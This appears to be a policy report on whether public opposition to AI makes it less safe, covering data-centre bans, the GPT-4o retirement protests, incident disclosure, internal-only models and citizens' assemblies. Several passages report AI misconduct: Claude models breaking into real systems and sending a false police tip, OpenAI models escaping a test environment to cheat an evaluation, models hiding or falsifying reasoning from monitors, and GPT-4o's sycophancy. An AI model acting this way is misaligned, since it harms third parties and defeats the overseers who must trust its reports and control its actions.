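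A move abroad is more worrying because another government could demand access to the chips or the models on them, and American inspectors would find it harder to check what a company was training there. But the evidence that opposition is driving companies abroad is thin. The Cato Institute mentions that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia and that Elon Musk has again suggested putting data centres in space. Google could have had other reasons for building in Malaysia, such as serving customers in Asia, and Cato doesn't show that it would have spent the money in Ohio if voters had been less opposed to data centres.

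The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) warns that moratoriums on data centres shift advantage to other countries without solving the problems that upset people. One of its examples is Dublin, where limited grid capacity delayed new connections for several years. The institute is mainly concerned with prosperity and competitiveness. It expects the advantage to go to countries that "govern the transition more effectively", in which case AI might be safer there. Moving data centres abroad makes AI less safe only if the new host country governs AI less well.

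The blocked data centres might also never be built elsewhere, which would make computing power scarcer for everyone. As an early sign of this, the National Law Review reports market commentary suggesting that existing data centres are becoming more valuable and may command higher rents. The Cato Institute expects small and mid-sized businesses to have the most trouble finding capacity. If so, university researchers and nonprofits that rent chips to study AI safety would also struggle, while a large developer with long contracts would be barely affected. Inside a company, safety researchers compete for chips with the people who train the next model and with paying customers. Nobody seems to have measured whether local bans have left these researchers with fewer chips.

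### Does any delay buy time?

Some people would welcome scarcer computing power, whatever the neighbours' reasons for wanting it, because any delay gives safety research and legislation time to catch up. Their case has become easier to make now that people inside the companies say development is outrunning safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report on the news site Axios, includes this statement and adds that Sam Altman has praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits.

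Whether a shortage of chips helps depends on how heavily safety research relies on them. Suppose that dangerous models are 24 months away, and researchers need 27 months to learn how to control them. Suppose also that a shortage makes all work that depends on computing power take 25% longer. The models then arrive after 30 months. If all the safety research depends on computing power too, it takes almost 34 months and still comes too late. If only a third of it does, it takes about 29 months, and the researchers finish in time.

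The numbers are invented, but the comparison applies more widely. Delay helps most with work that needs few chips, such as theory, training new researchers or getting a law through Congress, and least with experiments on large models. Unfortunately, some dangerous behaviour may appear only in large models.

The opposing view is that delay lets a less careful company take the lead. Suppose a careful company is nine months ahead of a careless one and plans to spend six of those months on testing. If local bans delay only the careful company, by five months, its lead shrinks to four months and it must either cut the tests or fall behind. If the bans delay both companies by five months, the lead is still nine months.

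The effect of bans on safety depends on which developers they delay. American bans don't slow a company that builds in China. Within the United States, they may well slow newcomers more than the leaders, who have already secured permits and electricity, and it isn't obvious that the newcomers are more careful. People who fear that development will relocate have a sound argument against any measure that slows only the most careful developers, but they have not shown that local bans do this. As with Germany's nuclear phase-out, the result depends on what replaces the projects people stop, and nobody knows yet what that will be for AI.

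A ban on data centres is a clumsy way to slow frontier AI. It can stop a data centre meant for hospital records or film streaming as easily as one meant for training a frontier model, and how long it lasts depends on local opinion rather than on whether anyone has shown that a model is safe. An agreement among developers to slow down together would avoid the problem of a careless rival getting ahead, but Ohio residents were not voting on such an agreement.

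### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, users made OpenAI bring back a model that, by the company's own measurements, handled people in crisis less well than its replacement. These users weren't opposed to AI, and many loved it, but they showed that public pressure can succeed even when it works against a safety improvement.

The model was GPT-4o, which had become more flattering to users after an update in April of that year. It was still sycophantic after OpenAI restored the earlier version, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, and people inside the company credited it with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users. On Thursday 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning.

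Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost as soon as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes one post, with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday Altman had promised to restore GPT-4o, and paying subscribers soon had it back. He said that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

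*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from around that week. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it as a tool, often for work. Many users were angry mainly because OpenAI had taken away their choice. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," one wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all in English on one network, so we can't infer from them what most ChatGPT users thought. But they suggest that the protesters were not rejecting safety as such, and that a few months' notice might have prevented some of the anger. Platformer recommended such notice for any model that did not risk catastrophic harm.

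The next episode was closer to resistance to a safety measure. In September OpenAI began testing a system that could switch to a more careful model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. After strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Subscribers could not turn it off, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who thought adults should choose the model that suits their own "risk tolerance".

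At a public Q&A in late October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others, and many came from people who feared that new mental health safeguards would take away their favourite chatbot. Altman told them that the model was harming some users, but promised to keep it available to paying adults for now.

### Was the old model really less safe?

OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o in conversations about mental health. The company reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. It also reported that experts reviewed 677 responses on difficult mental health topics and found 39% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

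Researchers outside the company got a more mixed result. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) ran each of three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations five times. Most of the conversations were with people in distress, and an AI judge scored every reply out of 10. These are the average scores for the oldest and newest of the three models.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
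| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Spotting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |
| Overall | 9.07 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy and in the overall score could easily be due to chance, but the other two probably aren't. In one conversation about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for spotting the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But in a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini much more readily gave advice that should have come from a professional. So users who complained that newer models had lost their empathy seem to have been wrong about that, though they had noticed a real change.

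This test has gaps. It used GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, not the one most paying users would have had instead of GPT-4o. And none of the 14 conversations was about delusions, one of the main harms people blame on GPT-4o. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for over a year, so it would appear in many of the cases even if it were no worse than other models.

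Other people think the model kept them alive. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he called its removal "evil". A former therapist warned that withdrawing it could itself lead to suicides. Nobody has counted how many deaths the model has contributed to or prevented.

### How the campaign ended

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had the improvements people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people. In internal meetings, officials said the company was also retiring the model because its potential for harm had been difficult to contain. By then OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing involving ChatGPT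 users, and the plaintiffs' lawyers credited the suits with pushing it to retire the model.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, but this time OpenAI didn't give in. Users had delayed it by about six months. By the end, members of the public were putting pressure on OpenAI from both sides, because bereaved relatives had sued the company.

The campaign may have had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI said the feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, gave users a control for warmth, and promised fewer preachy or overly cautious replies. These changes could be a harmless improvement in tone or a step back towards flattery, and we would need tests like Keeman and Keeman's to tell which.

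Some campaigners are still trying to save GPT-4o. In October 2026, as OpenAI prepared to withdraw the earliest version of the model from its service for software developers, one of them asked the company to publish the model's weights instead, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. That would be a much bigger concession than the one in August 2025, because OpenAI could never withdraw the model again. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users were protesting again in November, this time over the retirement of GPT-5.6. If companies come to fear these protests, they may hesitate to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

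### Does outrage make companies hide their mistakes?

A company that reports its own failures gives critics material that a secretive rival does not. If the company gets bad press for reporting them, others may decide to say nothing, and researchers and officials will then learn less about what goes wrong. This is plausible because fear of lawsuits already discourages companies from keeping frank records, as the founder of the AI Incident Database has complained.

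Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 offers a way to check this. Between 30 July and 9 September, the company disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after testers had told the models they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, though it could have chosen a more flattering description.

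Anthropic disclosed more a month later, although by then Coxon had resigned and the quarrel over slowing down had begun, so it can't have expected a kind reception. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, described Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

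This case shows no sign that bad publicity deters disclosure. Anthropic kept disclosing after the first round of bad publicity, and the police objected to how late they were told, which is a reason to report sooner. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recalls that OpenAI had also admitted that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

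However, this is weak evidence that outrage does no harm, because an incident that a company hides won't appear on anyone's list. Two companies that talk a lot about safety also can't represent the whole industry. Some incidents, like a break-in at another company, are hard to hide anyway. A better test would compare how soon and in how much detail several companies report similar incidents before and after a scandal.

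Financial losses may deter AI companies from disclosing safety problems more than public anger does. Shares in Anthropic, which is now a listed company, fell below their initial price before trading opened on 24 November, the day Mills reported its employees' fears about unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK. The report may not have caused the fall, since AI shares had already dropped heavily after the election. But executives who believed it did would have another reason not to disclose the next problem. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents, like California's and New York's, give them less freedom to stay silent.

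### Models that never leave the company

More than two dozen people told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which have models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these internal models could be released safely. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

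Public hostility could push companies to keep their best models for internal use. A company would avoid protests and lawsuits by releasing nothing alarming, while still using its best model to write code and do research, including on the model's successor. Outsiders would not know how capable the model was. Users could not catch its faults, as they caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, and legislators would be writing rules for products a generation behind it.

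Unreleased models can also cause harm outside the company that develops them, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself.

But the sources in the article described problems of control and did not blame public hostility. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can also teach it to cheat on them, and the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If a company can't control a model, holding it back is more responsible than selling it to millions of people. Employees did worry that their executives would put profit first, but that is usually a reason to release a model rather than hide it.

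The story also prompted objections to secrecy. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK. If members of Congress follow up, public alarm will have brought the hidden models under more scrutiny.

Developers can give outsiders some access to their models without a general release. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes one such idea, which is to offer the models' abilities through narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefit, but no one would learn much about the underlying model. Government testers would learn more if they were given access to it.

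A campaign that demanded only an end to releases could still win the kind of hollow victory Leicht warned about, because developers could keep training models. PauseAI's demand to halt training avoids this, provided somebody can verify that training has stopped.

### Which of these dangers has the best evidence?

Resistance from users can make AI less safe, as it did with GPT-4o. The record shows that users protested the model's withdrawal and the company reversed its decision three days later. Tests found the restored model worse at noticing when someone was in danger, though it is uncertain how much harm it did in the extra six months it stayed available. Because these users were defending an AI product, the case supports a worry about public pressure more than one about opposition to AI.

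The second possible risk is opposition to data centres. It has clearly delayed or stopped a great deal of construction, but the evidence doesn't show that this has affected safety. Nobody has shown that it delayed a frontier model, moved a project to a country with weaker rules, or left safety researchers with less computing power. A shortage of computing power might even make AI safer.

The risk that companies will keep models for internal use only ranks third because people at the companies are considering it, though their reasons seem to have little to do with voters' anger. The fear that public outrage will stop companies from publishing ranks last because Anthropic kept publishing through one of the most embarrassing autumns in the industry.

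## How should public engagement with AI policy be organised?

In the 1960s, several American federal programmes were supposed to give poor residents a say in plans for their neighbourhoods. Sherry Arnstein, a former government adviser on one of them, concluded that most of this involvement gave residents no power. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much influence citizens have over the result. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

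| Rung | What citizens get | What it might look like in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full management | Citizens run the body that licenses frontier models |
| 7. Delegated power | Most of the seats | Citizens can outvote the experts on that body |
| 6. Partnership | A right to negotiate | A government and an assembly must agree on safety limits |
| 5. Placation | Advice, or a few seats | Two lay members join a board of twelve |
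| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions | An agency invites comments |
| 3. Informing | One-way information | A company publishes a transparency report |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their "problem" | A company offers worried users a course on AI |
| 1. Manipulation | A place on a rubber-stamp committee | A company lists its citizen advisers in a press release |

Arnstein counted only the top three rungs of her ladder of participation as citizen power. She called consultation by itself a "window-dressing ritual" because it let officials claim they had listened without obliging them to do anything. *The Right to AI* places most AI practice no higher than informing or consultation. *The urban right to AI* similarly argues that user surveys and one-off consultations give people no enforceable influence.

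Consultation can also mislead officials. Surveys in Arnstein's time kept finding that poor mothers wanted playgrounds for small children, but most of the women didn't know what else they could ask for. They might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. People asked how a chatbot should behave are in a similar position if nobody tells them that a government could require safety tests.

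Consultation sometimes works. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed lessons in shopping because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit services instead.

The ladder measures only how much power the public has, so a higher rung isn't always better. A referendum on which test score should stop an AI model's release would rank near the top, but most voters would have no good way to decide. It is therefore more useful to ask which decisions the public should make than how much power it should have overall.

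### Which decisions suit an assembly?

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that people often lump together:

- Someone has to say what society values and how much risk it will accept. Citizens' assemblies suit this very well, because it calls for slow discussion of what people want.
- When something goes wrong, someone has to work out why. Specialists should do this, because it takes speed and expertise, and because some of the details may be too dangerous to share.
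- Someone has to respond to the emergency. Officials should do so, but within limits that an assembly helped to set in advance.
- Afterwards, someone has to judge whether the officials acted legitimately. An assembly can do this too.

Other proposals also have the public set goals and experts do the technical work. Xiyue's proposal adds a timetable, in which citizens contribute before and after a crisis but don't intervene during it. Goals and technical work aren't fully separate, since choosing how strict a safety test should be involves both facts and values.

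### What if a new model turns out to be dangerous?

Suppose a company's testers find that an unreleased model can guide an untrained person through most of the work of making a dangerous virus. Xiyue's division of tasks might work as follows (the agency and deadlines are invented).

| When | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The year before | How much risk is acceptable, and what officials may do in an emergency | An assembly recommends and the legislature votes |
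| Days 1 to 3 | Whether the model really has this ability | Company and government testers |
| Day 3 | Whether to suspend the model | The head of a safety agency, within the limits |
| Day 30 | Whether the suspension continues | A court |
| Six months later | Whether the company and officials behaved properly | A new assembly |

The assembly's first job is hard because officials will sometimes be wrong. Suppose one new model in 20 is dangerous, and the agency's quick test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 200 models, the test would flag nine of the ten dangerous ones and 19 of the 190 safe ones. If officials suspended every flagged model, 19 of the 28 suspensions would be mistakes.

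People can decide whether nine correct suspensions are worth 19 mistaken ones without knowing how the test works. They might accept the mistakes as long as no suspension lasts more than 30 days without a court's approval. They could also say who should get the benefit of the doubt, which would give the agency's head some guidance when one tester thinks the model's instructions would work and another thinks an amateur would fail in the laboratory.

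An assembly can't foresee every kind of emergency. One that met in 2024 might have let officials block a model's release without considering that the company could still use it internally, which became a serious concern in 2026. An assembly would do better to set limits on officials' powers, such as the power to inspect a model, suspend its use or warn the public, than to list the incidents that would justify using each one.

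The later review would require little technical information. Its members would ask when the company knew, whom it told and whether the agency kept to the 30 days, and they could do this without seeing the instructions for making the virus. Anyone could judge, for instance, whether Anthropic's two-month delay over the false police tip was too long. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because a justified suspension may look like panic if no harm followed. The reviewers should therefore judge officials by what the officials knew at the time.

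None of this binds anyone unless a legislature makes the limits law and someone is held accountable for breaking them. Xiyue doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what should follow from a critical review. Without enforcement and consequences, the assembly is on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder (consultation), or at best the fifth (placation).

### What is each method good for?

An assembly is only one way to involve the public, and it's too slow and expensive for most questions.

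| Method | Cost | Time | Who takes part | What they learn | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open comment | Low | Weeks or months | Whoever hears about it, often insiders | Little | Advice |
| Survey | Low | Days or weeks | A representative sample | Little | Advice |
| Deliberative poll | Medium to high | A few days, plus preparation | A representative sample | A fair amount | Advice |
| Citizens' assembly | High | Usually months | A small group chosen by lot | A lot | Usually advice |
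| Referendum | High | Months | Everyone who votes | Depends on the campaign | Often binding |
| Lay members on an oversight body | Low | Continuous | A handful of people | A lot, over time | A vote, if they have one |

France spent €6.7 million on a climate assembly of 150 people, or nearly €45,000 per member, while the online process that Konya and colleagues tested cost less than $7 per person. Participants in the online process read background material and rated one another's answers, which gave them more chance to consider the issues than a survey does, but much less than months of meetings would. The online process would be a reasonable way to ask about a chatbot's behaviour, but the more expensive method should be used for emergency powers over frontier AI.

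Open comment is useful for finding out things that officials don't know. A hospital technician who has seen how staff really use an AI system can be worth a thousand people who merely dislike it. To improve such consultations, Aaronson and Moreno recommend that governments:

- explain the subject in plain language
- advertise widely, with the help of people the public trusts
- hold regular online town halls
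- reach people who lack internet access
- respond to what they hear.

The last of these probably matters most. Across OECD countries, only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. Officials could publish the main requests, with their decision on each and the reason for it, which would cost little. More advertising would bring in more people, but participants would still be self-selected, so officials shouldn't count comments as votes.

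Lay members of an oversight body can see confidential material and are already in place when something goes wrong. But Arnstein warned that a few hand-picked residents on a board are easy to outvote. They achieved more with good technical help and an organised community behind them. Two lay members of an AI safety agency would need their own adviser, and a right to publish their disagreements would give them some influence even when they lost a vote.

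Governments can also combine methods, such as an assembly and a public vote. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, asked 20 randomly selected residents what to do with 165 acres of public land. After 30 hours of discussion over two weekends, the residents proposed a mix of recreation, restored habitat and cultural spaces. A group that wanted a single use for the land then forced a public vote, and the city council put the assembly's plan on the ballot too. The assembly's plan won 67% support and the rival plan 45%, so some people must have voted for both.

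Lukensmeyer, who has organised public deliberation for decades, sees the vote as a sign of trust in the assembly, but a plan with something for everyone may be popular however it came about. Twenty people is also a very small group. If 5% of a city's residents are deaf, a simple lottery for 20 places will choose no deaf person about 36% of the time. With 150 places, that would almost never happen.

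Putting an assembly's AI rules to a referendum would give them more authority, but the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, has no national referendums.

### Do governments follow the advice?

President Emmanuel Macron created the French Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after a planned rise in the carbon tax set off the Yellow Vest protests. Its 150 members had to find socially just ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They worked for nine months, and lawyers helped turn their ideas into draft laws. Macron promised to submit their proposals unfiltered to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations, but a president did not have the power to deliver all of this.

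The French government acted on more of the climate convention's recommendations than many people think. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of them, and another 51% in modified form. If those shares cover all 149 proposals, it adopted about 30 unchanged, altered 76 and left out 43. Whether that counts as success depends on how much it altered the 76.

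The government preferred incentives to regulation, which is discouraging for AI safety because most measures that would restrain a frontier developer are regulations. It was also more responsive to detailed recommendations, which is a good reason to give an AI assembly a narrow question and legal support. A government can easily praise a general call for safer AI without acting on it.

The convention had less success with the public. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) observed its meetings for *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* and found that members agreed with each other but won little support outside. Members tended to see the wider public as an obstacle to a coherent plan, and chose not to put most of their proposals to a referendum. Governments can drop proposals more safely when few voters have heard of them.

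Ireland has the most famous successes. Irish voters approved same-sex marriage with 62% of the vote in 2015, after a body made up of citizens and politicians recommended it. In 2018, 66% voted to end a near-total ban on abortion, as a citizens' assembly had recommended. In the assembly's own vote, 64% favoured access to abortion without restriction, close to the national result, according to Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*.

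In March 2024, 67% of Irish voters rejected a new constitutional definition of the family and 73% rejected a clause on care. Both proposals followed an assembly on gender equality, which had wanted the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's version only asked the state to "strive to support" care within families. Glennon thinks the abortion assembly succeeded because many people already wanted change, the assembly had one topic, and voters could see what law would follow. The gender equality assembly, by contrast, made 45 recommendations on subjects from domestic violence to women in politics.

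Most recommendations from Irish citizens' assemblies never reach a referendum, so it's harder to tell what became of them. *What happens after a citizens' assembly* (politicalreform.ie, 2018) records that the government never formally responded to 12 recommendations on reforming parliament, yet parliament carried out most of them. The government rejected other recommendations that dealt with economic and social rights.

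Official figures can make a government's response to a citizens' assembly look stronger than it is. *Government publishes response to recommendations of the Citizens’ Assembly on Biodiversity Loss* (Government of Ireland, 2024) reported that over 90% of the assembly's recommendations were "in progress" or "implemented". According to the Citizens’ Assembly (2024), only 15 of the 159 recommendations (9%) were being implemented. Another 134 were "in progress", which could describe almost any amount of work, and ten were neither.

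France and Ireland are also among the better cases. Giraudet and colleagues wrote that nearly 200 mini-publics around the world had mostly been inconsequential, and that politicians had picked out the conclusions they liked. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a review of the research on national climate assemblies, found that few had clearly affected policy, though it notes that effects can take many years to appear. On this record, an AI assembly could expect to get part of what it asked for, and the rules companies most disliked would probably be the hardest to get.

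### Can an assembly keep up with AI?

France's second convention, on end-of-life care, was quicker than the first, but an AI company could still release a new model in the time it took. The convention's 184 members met for 27 days over four months, according to DemocracyNext's *End of Life Citizens’ Assembly Concludes with 92% Consensus*.

A permanent assembly would at least avoid starting from nothing each time. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, describes how Brussels's permanent climate assembly took up responsible digital technology in autumn 2026 with about 65 residents. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for the national government to set up a properly funded standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with a continuing role in decisions.

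That call came from a one-day event in spring 2026 for 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. They were not a random sample, so their support doesn't show that most Britons want an assembly. But the university cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

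Members of a standing assembly might turn into insiders, so they should serve for a limited time. An assembly of 90 could replace 30 members every four months, so that each member serves for a year and 60 always have at least four months' experience. It could revise the emergency limits three times a year, as new kinds of risk appeared. It couldn't respond to a dangerous model within three days, so the limits have to exist beforehand.

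### How can people judge what they may not see?

Companies keep many test results secret for commercial reasons, and publishing some of them would help people do harm. An assembly can often work from a summary, but its members can't tell whether the summary is honest.

Arnstein described a neighbourhood council that endorsed a new welfare centre and discovered only after it opened that the centre just referred people to the same old offices across town. The members hadn't asked the important questions and had no technical adviser of their own. An AI assembly could choose an adviser with access to the full test results, who would tell members whether the summary they had been given was fair. Members would have to trust the adviser, but the adviser would be their choice rather than the AI company's.

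Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago suggest that AI could represent people in discussions they can't join. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that interview people and then deliberate for them. A company might show such an agent information it wouldn't show the public, and the agent could deal with technical subjects that would take a person weeks to learn.

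The Habermas Machine, an earlier and less ambitious system from 2024, drafts statements for a group from its members' opinions and criticisms. People often preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, but the members still have to supply every opinion themselves.

In the new study, 746 Americans divided imaginary budgets among AI safety priorities. For example, a privacy budget might go partly to limits on government surveillance and partly to rules about consent. Each participant tried three processes on different topics.

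| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Representation by an agent | An agent interviewed the participant, then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget | 6.1 |

People preferred to speak for themselves, though they rated direct discussion and representation by an agent as about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, as measured by a longer questionnaire. On the simple scale in the table, agents closed about 53% of the gap. None of the three processes included discussion with other humans, and participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with such a discussion.

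An agent's instructions also affected how much influence it had. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the group's budget came to what each person had wanted. If someone wants to split 100 points 40, 30, 20 and 10 across four priorities, and the group gives each priority 25, the group has moved 20 points from where that person wanted them, so the similarity is 80 out of 100.

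People got closer to what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific amounts. Exaggerating the amounts worked less well than stating them honestly. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude. A person who knew this could take influence from one who didn't. In the study with human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

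The study didn't test agents with confidential information. If an agent changed its position after reading a confidential test result, the person it represented couldn't find out why, and so couldn't tell whether the change was justified or a mistake. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify people's input, not to replace it. Agents could be useful on minor technical questions that nobody would otherwise put to the public, but they would be a poor substitute for people in deciding how much risk a society should accept.

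### Who sets the agenda?

CAST points out that a sponsor can influence an assembly by choosing its topic, designing its format and deciding how to respond. The committee that ran France's climate convention strongly shaped the discussion, but members still had enough freedom to drop the carbon tax from the agenda. Members of an AI assembly should also be free to add questions, including whether to train more powerful models at all, which the companies' own consultations left out.

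Sponsors can also promise, before the first meeting, to answer every recommendation by a set date and give reasons. Giraudet and colleagues want a clear commitment of this kind, so that members know from the start what will happen to their proposals. The permanent assembly in Paris went further by holding workshops where members, politicians and officials turned 43 recommendations into 20 measures, according to DemocracyNext's *From recommendations to implementation*. Such workshops make the city more likely to act, but they also give officials a chance to soften proposals they dislike.

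Hélène Landemore, who used the theorem about diverse problem-solvers to defend democracy, would avoid such sponsors. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she argues that a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments could slow frontier development. The Citizens' Track on AI, which campaigns to bring community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance, has sent the United Nations recommendations on how to support such work.

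A global assembly would suit a risk that crosses borders better than a national one. But if it were independent of every government and company, none of them would be committed to slowing down at its request. Governments would have to agree beforehand to act on its conclusions, but in May 2026 American voters were almost evenly divided on whether their country should coordinate its AI rules with others.
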